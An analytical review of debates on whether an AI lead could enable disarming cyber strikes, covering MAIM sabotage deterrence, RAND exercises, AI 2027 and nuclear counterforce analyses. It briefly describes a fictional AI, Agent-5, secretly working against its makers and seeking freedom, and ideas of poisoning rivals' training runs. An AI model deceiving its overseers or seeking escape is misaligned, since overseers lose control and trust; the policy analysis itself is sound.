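### Fearon on nuclear weapons and Mueller on fear

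In September 2025 RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of five essays whose editors included Horowitz, Mitre and Predd. Kreps, Brundage and their colleagues disagree about where the main danger lies, and only James Fearon directly addresses a splendid first strike.

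Fearon, a political scientist, argues that AGI will not enable a reliable splendid first strike against a nuclear power that has arranged its forces well. The task is enormously complex, and the attacker can't test its plan in the real world. The defender can use decoys, move its forces at random, air-gap its computers or find other ways of delivering its warheads. Fearon also doubts that AGI could provide a perfect defence against the missiles that survived. So even a country with a huge economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

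Fearon and Mitre both use the phrase "splendid first", but they can both be right, because Fearon is writing about nuclear retaliation and Mitre about cyber retaliation. Decoy missiles, for example, wouldn't protect a rival's hackers. Fearon's point about testing, however, also applies to Mitre's strike, because a country can't rehearse an attack on a rival's real cyber forces without warning them.

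If Fearon is right, a disarming cyber strike against a major nuclear power is unrealistic, but leaders might still believe it could work. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what decision-makers believe, and that fear that a rival is about to acquire this capability could provoke a preventive attack even if the capability is a fantasy. Miles Brundage similarly warns that a state which thinks its deterrent is about to fail may feel an "imperative to strike first". In these cases, the attacker is the state that thinks it is losing, as in Aschenbrenner's footnote about data centres.

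Mitre shares this worry. He listed instability as the fifth problem in his testimony and wrote that perceptions of a first-mover advantage could become as critical as the technology itself. At a briefing in June 2025, he added that progress on one of his five problems could make another worse. His own advice is an example, since a government that searches for a wonder weapon may frighten a rival into doing the same. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants in RAND's crisis exercises who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive responses.

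Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when no government knows what its rivals can do. She argues that a faster and more transparent race might be safer because it would shorten that period. But transparency is poorly suited to hacking, because a state that displays an exploit helps its rival repair the flaw, whereas it can display a new missile and still use it later. Inspections would also be difficult. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military AI often work the same way, so inspectors would have to look into a country's economic and military secrets to tell them apart.

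### A strategy for surviving a rival's lead

Mueller later proposed a response with Frelinger. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States endangers itself by racing in the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will enjoy an "overwhelming and enduring" advantage. In nuclear strategy, to ride out an attack is to absorb it and retaliate afterwards. Frelinger and Mueller draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry and want to reduce what any country could gain by attacking during the transition to AGI.

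Their strategy is mainly to make the US AI industry and the systems around it more resilient, and to develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons. The United States would not try to win the AI race or slow it down. Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, and to leave American leaders as many options as possible once advanced AI exists.

This approach doesn't require settling whether a wonder weapon is possible. If Mitre's cyber strike is feasible, a country that has prepared to absorb it will lose less. If it isn't, the same preparations may persuade leaders that they can safely wait, which addresses the fear that Mueller described. Danzig's advice to patch early serves a similar purpose, although he also wants to place exploits in the opponent's systems, which would make the opponent less secure.

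Nuclear deterrence became steadier during the Cold War when both superpowers had forces that could survive a first strike. But if only the United States becomes resilient, and it also has the best AI, China may conclude that Washington could attack and then withstand the retaliation. Beijing could reduce that danger by making its own systems resilient, but that would take time, and it might not trust the United States to wait.

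## Superintelligence Strategy: cyberweapons that leave nuclear deterrence standing

A government that fears a rival's AI lead could sabotage the rival's AI projects before they produce a weapon, instead of making its own systems resilient. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that great powers will threaten such sabotage, and want to turn that threat into a stable system of deterrence. They expect rivals to fear cyberweapons, among other inventions, but their argument doesn't rely on a cyberweapon defeating a nuclear arsenal.

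Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang released "Superintelligence Strategy" in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the AI company Scale AI.

### Two degrees of dominance

Hendrycks and his co-authors describe two degrees of advantage that a large AI lead might bring. Subnuclear dominance is the power to subdue rivals while their nuclear deterrent still works. A strategic monopoly would also overturn the nuclear balance, leaving its holder free to shape the world as it liked.

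"Superintelligence Strategy" classes a cyberweapon able to destroy a state's critical infrastructure as a route to subnuclear dominance, which would leave nuclear deterrence in place. A strategic monopoly would come from other inventions: sensors that find submarines, systems that track mobile missile launchers, and defences that stop any missiles the victim still launches. Aschenbrenner made much the same distinction between cyberweapons and technologies that could defeat a nuclear deterrent.

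In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post announcing the paper, Hendrycks wrote that a strategic monopoly probably requires undermining mutual assured destruction. He called this "a high bar" but thought a country with superintelligence might achieve it in several ways. The paper does not class cyberweapons among the means of undermining nuclear deterrence, so citing it as evidence that hacking could disarm a nuclear power misreads it.

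Destroying infrastructure also differs from disabling armed forces. Power stations and telephone networks mainly serve civilians. A military depends on them too, but it has its own generators and radios and could probably keep fighting for a while after the national grid failed.

A subnuclear weapon could still start a nuclear war. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) note that American generals have indicated they would respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. An attack that wrecked a whole country's infrastructure would surely qualify. The weapon's owner might use it against a state without nuclear weapons, or threaten a nuclear-armed state with a smaller attack, but could not safely use it at full scale against a nuclear-armed state.

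Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, to convey how large the gap might be. The comparison fits subnuclear dominance better than a strategic monopoly, because the Aztecs had no way to destroy Spanish cities after losing their own. It also overstates how decisive technology was. Cortés needed about two years and many thousands of indigenous allies to take the Aztec capital, and smallpox had reached the city before its final siege.

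### If the weapon also cut launch orders

Suppose a cyberweapon shut down a country's electricity and telephones and also cut the links that carry launch orders to its missiles and submarines. Superintelligence Strategy does not assign such a weapon to either category. By the paper's definitions, its category would depend on whether the victim's deterrent still worked, which would depend on what happened after the links failed.

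If the country had authorised its crews to launch when they lost contact with their leaders, the deterrent would still work, and an attack defined as subnuclear could lead to a nuclear launch. If engineers restored contact after a day, the attacker's strategic monopoly would last only that day. The cyberweapon would provide a strategic monopoly by itself only if contact stayed cut and nobody could launch without it.

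Both sides might be unsure which of these situations they were in. Some cables and power lines may serve both civilians and the armed forces, so an attacker who meant to hit only civilian infrastructure could cut a military link by accident. The victim would see its communications failing and might conclude that someone was trying to disarm it. Its leaders would then have a reason to launch nuclear weapons while they still could.

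The boundary between the two categories would be easier to keep if hackers could not reach launch systems. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney expects nuclear states to be able to air-gap these systems thoroughly.

### What the paper cites

Superintelligence Strategy cites only two sources for the general idea of "superweapons", its word for inventions of this kind. They are Mitre and Predd, and Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who writes about AI and nuclear strategy. Most of the individual weapons have no source. The citation to Mitre and Predd adds little, since their cyber strike was a hypothetical example with a different target, the enemy's hackers.

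Hendrycks and colleagues give better reasons for worrying about infrastructure in discussing terrorists and other rogue actors. They conclude that AI hacking would favour attackers against utilities, which often run software with known flaws for years because they can't interrupt service to install a fix or because the company that wrote the software no longer exists. This supports the claim that a capable attacker could break into many utilities. It gives weaker support to the claim that an attacker could destroy them all at once, which would also require understanding how each one works and causing damage that persists despite repairs.

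"Superintelligence Strategy" is more cautious about missile defence than about cyberweapons, and acknowledges that industrial capacity sets limits on it. Since a cyberweapon needs no factories, a country might have subnuclear dominance for years before it could attempt a strategic monopoly.

In their later reply, Hendrycks and Khoja rely less on any one weapon. They list missile defences, drones and "comprehensively destructive cyberweapons", but think it matters more that a country with far better AI would develop and field new inventions faster than anyone else. Their argument could therefore survive if a particular weapon turned out to be impossible, but this also makes it harder to test.

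### Sabotage before the weapon exists

Hendrycks and his co-authors do not recommend that the United States race for these weapons. They argue that Russia and China would see an American project to build superintelligence as a threat to their survival and would act before it succeeded. In their TIME article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they write that Vladimir Putin has little chance of getting superintelligence first but would not "stand idly by" if an American monopoly on power were imminent.

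"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each power leaves its AI projects exposed to sabotage by the others, so none dares to make an outright bid for dominance. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of sabotaging a project before it yields a weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore think it could work even if the victim never learned who was responsible.

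The sabotage would probably start with hacking. Hackers could quietly degrade a model's training so that the model performed worse than its makers expected, which Hendrycks and colleagues liken to Stuxnet. If that failed, a rival could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant. Missile strikes on data centres would be a last resort.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states should reserve more severe sabotage for especially dangerous projects. Their main example is an "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research that AI systems carry out fully autonomously. A rival would have most to fear from waiting at this point, because such research could start an intelligence explosion.

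### Can the weaker state hack the stronger one?

MAIM assumes that a state losing the AI race can still get into the leader's most important computers. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is true of AI companies now. They describe security at most of them as "remarkably lax" and point out that the data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily. Better protection would take time and money that a company could spend on staying ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues consider security that could keep out a superpower "implausible".

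MAIM's reliance on cyber sabotage is hard to reconcile with a cyberweapon that could wreck a country. An AI able to find flaws throughout a rival's infrastructure could presumably find many of the flaws in its own data centre, so a country with a decisive advantage in hacking would also be the hardest to sabotage by hacking. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, "a dangerously unstable situation".

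The two claims can both be true at different times. A rival might be able to sabotage a project this year but not two years later, and MAIM requires only that it act before the leader gains its advantage. This assumes that the rival can foresee the danger and prepare in time. If the sabotage took as long to prepare as Stuxnet did, the rival's hackers would need access to the data centres long before a recursion began. Hendrycks and Khoja expect them to have it, because military hackers routinely prepare such attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence. By their account, David Abecassis, whose criticisms appear in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, thinks it might take only days to weeks.

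Sabotaging AI projects is also easier than carrying out a disarming cyber strike, because the saboteur has to damage only a handful of projects. Delaney counts sabotage as significant if it delays American AI development by six months, but a delay that long would be a poor result for an attacker trying to prevent retaliation. A weaker state might therefore be able to sabotage AI projects even if it couldn't win a cyber war.

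Sabotage might work without damaging anything. Delaney observes that China could plant malicious code in an American training run, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the United States unable to trust its own models in sensitive military work. That would be a particular problem for anyone planning a disarming cyber strike, since the attacker would have to rely on the model for thousands of simultaneous intrusions and could not try again if it misbehaved.

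The leader could respond by attacking the saboteurs. If Mitre's splendid first cyber strike were possible, it would disable the hackers that the easiest forms of MAIM depend on. The leader would not need superintelligence to do this. The weaker state would still have its missiles, but its only options short of using them would be spies and saboteurs on the ground.

The usual precedents involve strong states sabotaging weaker ones, so they offer little evidence about whether a weaker state could sabotage a stronger one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. Iran and North Korea were far weaker than the countries that attacked them, and Germany was fighting a coalition. Weaker states have stolen secrets from stronger ones, which is easier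 than sabotage.

Supporters of MAIM partly avoid the problem by asking the leader to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should forgo the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can look inside the projects and sabotage them without using missiles. Frelinger and Mueller instead want a more resilient American AI industry. A leader that followed the MAIM advice would also make its models easier to steal, so it might lose the lead it needed for the cyberweapon.

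### Would fear of the weapon lead to sabotage?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that countries would fear a rival's lead in AI enough to resort to sabotage. They estimate that China was only about six months behind the United States at the time of writing, and think it could probably steal an American model if it wanted one. They also expect nuclear states to be able to protect their arsenals against AI-enabled attacks. A country that trusts its deterrent has less reason to risk a war by attacking a rival's data centre.

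Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a gap of months into a huge gap in ability. In the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a reader defending the paper added that stealing a model is also sabotage, since it narrows the gap. These replies are strongest if superintelligence threatens a strategic monopoly. If it offers only subnuclear dominance, the rival can still deter an invasion and has less reason to sabotage.

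Nuclear threats might also protect AI projects from sabotage. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the United States declared in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China might therefore decide that sabotaging American AI projects was too dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, regard sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total power, and expect international norms to become more tolerant of it as governments understand the stakes. Damaging one data centre is also much less provocative than destroying a country's infrastructure, so nuclear threats should deter the leader in AI from using a cyberweapon more readily than they deter its rivals from sabotage.

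*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, RAND, 2025) questions whether the threat of sabotage would stop the leading state. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote it, a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow the leading state by forcing it to spend heavily on protection, and could push it towards less risky methods of research.

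Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect superintelligence in American hands to leave it almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then carry out effective sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that all three would happen. The figures are one analyst's judgements, and the 70 percent refers to what China would believe, whether or not the belief was correct.

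Better cyber defences would not necessarily make the leading country safer. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

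## Scenario forecasts, policy exercises and independent analyses

Hendrycks and his co-authors predicted in general terms that rivals would sabotage each other's AI projects. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar contest month by month, in a story where the United States and China hack each other while racing to build superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland is a forecaster who leads the all-time rankings of a RAND forecasting project. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They present the story as their best guess and give it two endings.

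### What the AI systems in *AI 2027* can hack

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose models run from Agent-1 to Agent-5, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Agent-1 appears in late 2025 and is a good hacker, largely as a side effect of being trained to write code and browse the web. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario for general readers, predicts that real AI will scare people with hacking before it scares them with bioterrorism, partly because it is improving so quickly at coding.

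In the scenario, Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers in early 2027, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once, which find and exploit weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. The Pentagon considers this a critical advantage, for much the same reason that Mitre worried about a million programmers.

In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals the American AI model Agent-2 within weeks. The active part of the theft takes less than two hours, but it depends on an insider's credentials and years of earlier spying inside the company. Russia tries to steal the same model and fails because it started too late and infiltrated the wrong places. The US president then orders cyberattacks on the Chinese AI company DeepCent, the first time in the scenario that the United States uses its AI lead to attack. The attacks do no serious immediate damage because China expected them and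 had already moved 40 percent of its AI computing power to a single air-gapped site, where it kept teams apart from one another.

In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-4 has superhuman hacking ability by September 2027, and OpenBrain uses it for defence. Some copies attack the company's own network to find flaws, and others patch them. In October, American officials again consider sabotaging the Chinese project, and the narrator says this would probably take "kinetic strikes" (physical attacks such as bombing). Kokotajlo and his co-authors evidently don't assume that a superhuman hacker could shut down even one well-protected AI project.

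In the version of *AI 2027* where the race continues, an AI system called Agent-5 tells officials in November 2027 that it could carry out "untraceable cyberattacks on China" and win the arms race. This is the scenario's boldest promise about hacking, and Agent-5 makes it while secretly working against its makers and seeking more freedom from them. No disarming cyber strike follows, and both countries spend 2028 building drones, missiles and interceptors. According to a footnote, undersea drones would neutralise a second strike by following enemy submarines and attacking them all at once. The same footnote mentions hacking as a form of espionage.

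### The "blind and defenseless" question

The scenario's closest passage to a disarming cyber strike is set in August 2027, when American defence officials start to take seriously some possibilities that had been hypothetical a year earlier. One is that AI makes hacking so powerful that a six-month lead would leave a rival "blind and defenseless". This is written as a "What if" question expressing the characters' fear, and the story never shows whether they are right.

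The officials ask separately whether AI might undermine nuclear deterrence, so their question about hacking may not cover nuclear weapons. At this point in the scenario, China is only two months behind, a third of the lead they are imagining. *AI 2027* predicts that officials will worry about such a strike, but it doesn't predict that a six-month lead would be enough, since the officials only ask whether it would be.

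### The forecast behind the story

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement by one of the scenario's co-authors, gives the team's own estimates of what hacking could achieve. It measures each side's ability by its "hacking horizon", the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long a team of five top professionals would need. It also estimates how much each side's sabotage slows the other's AI research.

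| | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's hacking horizon | 50 minutes | 5 hours | 400 hours | 200,000 hours |
| DeepCent's hacking horizon | 12 minutes | 2 hours | 100 hours | 4,000 hours |
| Slowdown OpenBrain causes | under 1% | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| Slowdown DeepCent causes | under 1% | 1% | 3% | 5% |

At 2,000 working hours a year, 200,000 hours is a century of work for the five professionals. OpenBrain's horizon at that point is 50 times DeepCent's, although DeepCent is only about three months behind in the story. In December 2025, when the gap was about six months, the ratio was roughly four. This is the scenario's best argument for taking short leads seriously, since a few months can matter far more once AI is speeding up its own development.

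Even so, Dean expects this enormous advantage to slow the Chinese project by only 40 percent. He estimates that DeepCent's AI would still multiply the pace of its research by 200, compared with about 333 without sabotage. He thinks China avoids worse damage only by keeping its teams and computers extremely isolated. Each side's AI also keeps inventing defences and patching flaws as the attacks improve, and he tentatively expects that during 2028 both countries will be approaching a limit that favours the defender.

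His estimate rests partly on a poll of ten people at a security forecasting session in January 2025. They judged that the United States would need a hacking horizon about 23 times China's to gain one extra month of lead from three months of mutual sabotage. Ten guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that people who think about AI security did not expect a large advantage in skill to be decisive quickly.

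The hacking horizons for 2027 also depend on the story's intelligence explosion. Dean started from Cybench, a set of 40 problems from hacking competitions, the hardest of which took the fastest human team 25 hours. Competition problems always have a solution, and he assumed that a team facing a real target would try about five approaches before one worked. He therefore treated a perfect Cybench score as a horizon of five hours. Beyond that point he had no test to extrapolate from, so he assumed that hacking ability would grow along with AI's ability to speed up AI research. That assumption produces the rise from five hours to 200,000 in one year, so readers who doubt the explosion have no separate reason to believe the hacking figures.

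A failed attack on DeepCent doesn't show that an attack on a whole military would fail. China's AI site is new, compact and built with American hackers in mind, while an army has thousands of older systems and can't rebuild them all in a year. But a military is also a much larger target, and slowing its work by 40 percent would not stop it from firing back.

In July 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-authors added a year and a half to their median date for an AI that can do all the coding work of a top company's best engineer. A note added that November explains that 2027 had been the single most likely year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. A delay to automated coding would also delay the hacking abilities that depend on it.

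Two of AI 2027's predictions for the period up to 2026 have held up reasonably well. The scenario puts DeepCent about six months behind in mid-2026, and estimates that IAPS cited that year put Chinese models three to seven months behind. The announcement of Mythos also fits the prediction that strong hacking ability would come early. Neither success is much evidence about what will happen in 2027, which the authors consider much harder to predict.

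### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

Officials have already had some practice at the conversation that *AI 2027* imagines, through a series of RAND crisis simulations called Day After AGI. According to RAND, the players take the parts of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. With one player leading the discussion as National Security Advisor, they work out what a development in AI means for the United States, consider options their staffs have prepared and recommend a response.

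The team had run 52 of these exercises, using nine scenarios, when Rich Girven of RAND described the series. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and people from industry had spent more than 1,400 hours in total playing in two-hour sessions, which works out to about 13 players a session. *Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports sessions of similar size for a later set on AI and biological threats, with 119 participants, including senior government officials, over ten runs.

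In Cyber Surprise, the scenario closest to a disarming cyber strike, China gains an advantage in AI-enabled hacking. The exercise assumes this advantage. It can show whether players would retaliate, negotiate or disconnect important systems, and how long they would take to decide, but not whether AI could really give China such an advantage, because it doesn't include either country's networks or the attack. Even if every group recommended striking first, that would be evidence only about American officials. Girven similarly describes the purpose of the series as preparedness, not prediction.

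How officials reason still matters if a mistaken fear of a rival's power can provoke an attack, as Mueller argued. Two Moonshots, an exercise that Predd and colleagues ran six times, shows that reasoning most clearly. Players first learned that China would spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second round, a leading American company claimed to have already reached AGI and asked the government for support.

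Players disagreed about what would follow if China developed advanced AI first. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were more willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

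The exercise doesn't prove that the belief caused the aggression. Players who already distrusted China might have been more likely both to expect a first-mover advantage and to favour a tough response. To test whether the belief itself had an effect, RAND would have to give otherwise similar groups different intelligence about how long an AI lead would last. The players recognised that much depended on how long a lead would last, and wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a rival's AGI would bring a durable advantage. This implies that they didn't think the government could do that yet.

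Exercises can also show which parts of a country would struggle under attack. *Red Kraken* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on a tabletop exercise about cyberattacks by AI agents. The exercise exposed problems at ports and transport authorities. *Red Kraken* recommends further games that vary the amount of warning, the order of the attacks, the cooperation of private companies and the risk of escalation. These games could show which factor most affects players' decisions, but someone would still have to decide beforehand how well each attack works.

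### Two analyses of a strike on nuclear forces

Two analyses from 2026 examine whether a lead in AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent, a question that the officials in *AI 2027* ask separately. In both analyses, attacks on NC3 play a supporting role.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, describes three ways an attacker could get around nuclear deterrence. It could make a splendid first strike, either destroying the rival's nuclear weapons or paralysing its command system. It could build defences good enough to stop whatever the rival launched. Or it could take what it wanted in steps too small to provoke a nuclear response, helped by AI propaganda and deniable attacks on the rival's industry and military research.

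The essay argues that paralysis probably would not last. To make it last, an attacker would have to destroy the main command posts and satellite links and sabotage any automatic system for retaliation. Even if the attacker killed many leaders and shut down the internet, a launch order could still go out through hardened satellites or a flying command post. The essay suggests that an attack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would more realistically block decisions for minutes or hours, giving the attacker time to hunt down the remaining weapons. Such a strike might work with a large technological lead, but the attacker could not be sure enough of success to justify the risk.

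Govind Pimpale, who also wrote *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, finds a successful strike more plausible. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* he imagines the United States or China attacking without warning in the mid-2030s. In peacetime most of a country's nuclear weapons sit in known places, such as silos, ports, airfields and garrisons. The attacker would have to destroy these weapons before the victim could launch them, find the few submarines at sea and intercept whatever is launched by the forces it misses.

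In Pimpale's scenario, hacking would help the attacker by slowing the victim's decision to launch. Before the victim can fire, sensors must detect the attack, leaders must receive and understand the warning, and the order must reach the crews. A missile from a nearby submarine could arrive in under ten minutes, but Pimpale expects leaders to need at least 15 to assess the situation and order a response. Malware that disabled a radar or made its readings look unreliable would add to the delay, and it would only have to work until nuclear warheads destroyed the silos.

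Pimpale writes that AI research has its "most direct leverage" on hacking command systems, since almost all of the work is software and intelligence. But he calls this kind of attack the hardest to guarantee, because the attacker can't probe the systems much without risking discovery. A victim that noticed the probing might repair the flaw, raise its alert level and send its submarines and mobile launchers out of reach. He considers slowing the launch decision the part of the plan that depends least on AI, because existing submarines and missiles can do much of it.

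Pimpale thinks cheap missile defence makes the plan viable. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with a 55 percent chance of success. Firing four at each warhead would stop it about 96 percent of the time if the shots were independent, but the whole stock would then cover only 11 warheads. He thinks AI could cut design and production costs enough for a superpower to afford thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in orbit.

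The other essay is much more pessimistic about defences in orbit. Interceptors circle the Earth, so only a few are in range of any launch site at any moment. By its estimate, the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably stop one North Korean Hwasong-18, and many times more for a faster modern missile. At that rate, Pimpale's 100,000 could stop about 60 Hwasong-18s launched together, or fewer of the faster missiles. He proposes using them against missiles that survive a first strike. They might be enough if the strike were very successful, but they would not stop a large arsenal that was mostly intact.

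Pimpale's plan depends on factories and rockets, and he estimates that it would take two to five years after a country gained a sufficient AI lead. He thinks the attacker would still stay ahead, because better AI would let it answer each countermeasure faster than the victim could devise the next. He concludes that the plan would "probably not" work against China, which has its own AI and would gain another year to strengthen its forces for each year that Washington remained unsure of success. Russia could lose its influence gradually as its economy fell behind, and smaller nuclear powers would be easier to disarm.

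The lead an attacker needs also depends on what it fears losing. In a discussion below the essay, a reader pointed out that an AI system might accept the destruction of nearly everything on its own side, since it could restore itself from surviving copies. The author agreed that an attacker with little to lose would need a smaller advantage. But a democratic American government would have to be almost certain of avoiding catastrophic retaliation before using such weapons against China.

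## What US commissions, Congress and the executive have said

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed that the United States race to build AGI, as it had raced to build the atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner had called for something similar about five months earlier, partly because he thought superhuman hacking could shut down a military. The commissioners did not mention hacking in their recommendation.

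Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000, while debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization. The commission can recommend laws but not pass them. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, said in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that it monitors both China and the executive branch. It usually holds six hearings a year, each co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat.

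### The Manhattan Project recommendation

The first recommendation in the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved, was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority for government orders, which suppliers must fill before any others. Unlike the original Manhattan Project, which was a secret Army programme, this one would mostly pay existing companies to go faster.

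The commissioners defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, which "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second half is much more demanding than the first and comes close to superintelligence. An AI that met it would be a better hacker than any person, so the programme would produce the kind of attacker that Aschenbrenner imagined. The commissioners didn't draw that conclusion or name any forces that AGI would disable.

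The USCC gave its reasons in a chapter of the full report, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). It wrote that whichever country leads in key technologies "will tip the balance of power in its favor", particularly where being first brings an advantage. It warned that Chinese progress might weaken deterrence in the Pacific, and that military uses of AI might give either country a strategic advantage in a conflict there. This claim is about winning a regional war, probably over Taiwan, and doesn't require either side to lose its ability to retaliate.

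The chapter's key findings list four military uses of AI that China is developing: unmanned systems, data processing, decision-making and "cognitive warfare", which means influencing how an enemy thinks. Hacking isn't on the list, and the closest finding is that Chinese scientists have claimed breakthroughs in using quantum technology to crack encrypted communications. The commissioners considered these claims difficult to confirm. According to The Decoder, the report also says China wants to use AI to exploit weaknesses in the US armed forces. Those weaknesses could include computer networks, but exploiting them wouldn't necessarily disarm the US.

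Most of the evidence in the chapter concerns who is ahead. USCC cited an estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculations for AI. It said Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 67 percent of the world cloud market, against roughly 8 percent for the three largest Chinese providers. It also judged that the United States led in AI models, and cited a McKinsey estimate that AI could add up to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. These figures are not evidence that the leader could disable another country's forces.

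The five-year gap in chip manufacturing is much larger than the gap of months between the best US and Chinese models. The commissioners noted that AI for national security probably needs only a fraction of the computing power that commercial AI does. China could therefore be years behind in making chips and still have enough for its military hackers.

### Objections to the race

Critics immediately objected that the commission was calling for a militarised race on very little evidence. The objection is fair as far as the chapter's key findings go, since none mentions AGI and they describe the United States as already leading in chips, computing power and models. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, defended the proposal by saying that the first countries to exploit periods of rapid technological change have often shifted the global balance of power.

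That is a reason to want AI early, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that one country could disarm another. It also doesn't settle whether inventing a technology matters more than adopting it, the question Mitre raised by citing Horowitz. The Manhattan Project is a mixed precedent. The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, and did not use that monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union.

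Commissioners were still discussing the proposal when Axios (2025) interviewed two of them the following February. Axios described broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, while neither the Trump administration nor Congress intended to regulate the AI industry much. A politician could support the race for commercial reasons, or out of dislike for Beijing, without having a view on first strikes.

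Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang objected that a government AI project would provoke sabotage. The fullest reply came from two people who wanted to help the government run one.

### Gladstone's advice to the government

Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security. They spent a year studying how a national project could work and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals and AI executives. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) wrote that the right kind of project could give the United States a "decisive" and possibly permanent advantage over its adversaries. A former cyber intelligence operator told them that superintelligence would "be a weapon for all intents and purposes".

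The published version is redacted, so it is hard to tell what the weapon would disable. Harris and Harris want the project to develop "AI-powered denial capabilities" that would let the United States stabilise the strategic environment, but they blacked out the description that follows the phrase, along with long passages on how to slow China down. Elsewhere they use "denial operations" for attacks on America's own AI supply chain, so by "denial" they may mainly mean sabotage of Chinese AI projects. The full version may describe an attack on China's armed forces, but the public version is not evidence that it does.

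The public parts describe a campaign to delay rival AI projects. The government would sabotage them from the start. Whenever American AI produced a new capability that could delay them further, the government would quickly add it to its offensive operations. This is closer to the sabotage in MAIM than to a disarming cyber strike.

Harris and Harris say that the United States needs a "substantial" lead, but do not say how many months. They also argue that it has no lead until its AI companies are secure, since China can steal whatever they invent. Security professionals told them that as an American company came close to superintelligence, China might copy its research, secretly sabotage its remaining work and give the stolen technology to Chinese companies to finish. In this scenario, China is behind in AI but uses ordinary hacking to get ahead, and faster American research makes the theft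 more valuable.

Most of the evidence comes from interviews with unnamed people. Insiders said that by February 2025 AI had written as much as half of the code at their company, and they expected this to reach 75 percent by the end of the year. This supports the view that AI could soon speed up its own development, but it provides little evidence of what the resulting systems could do to an army. The visible passages on the project's aims don't explain how an attack on an army would work.

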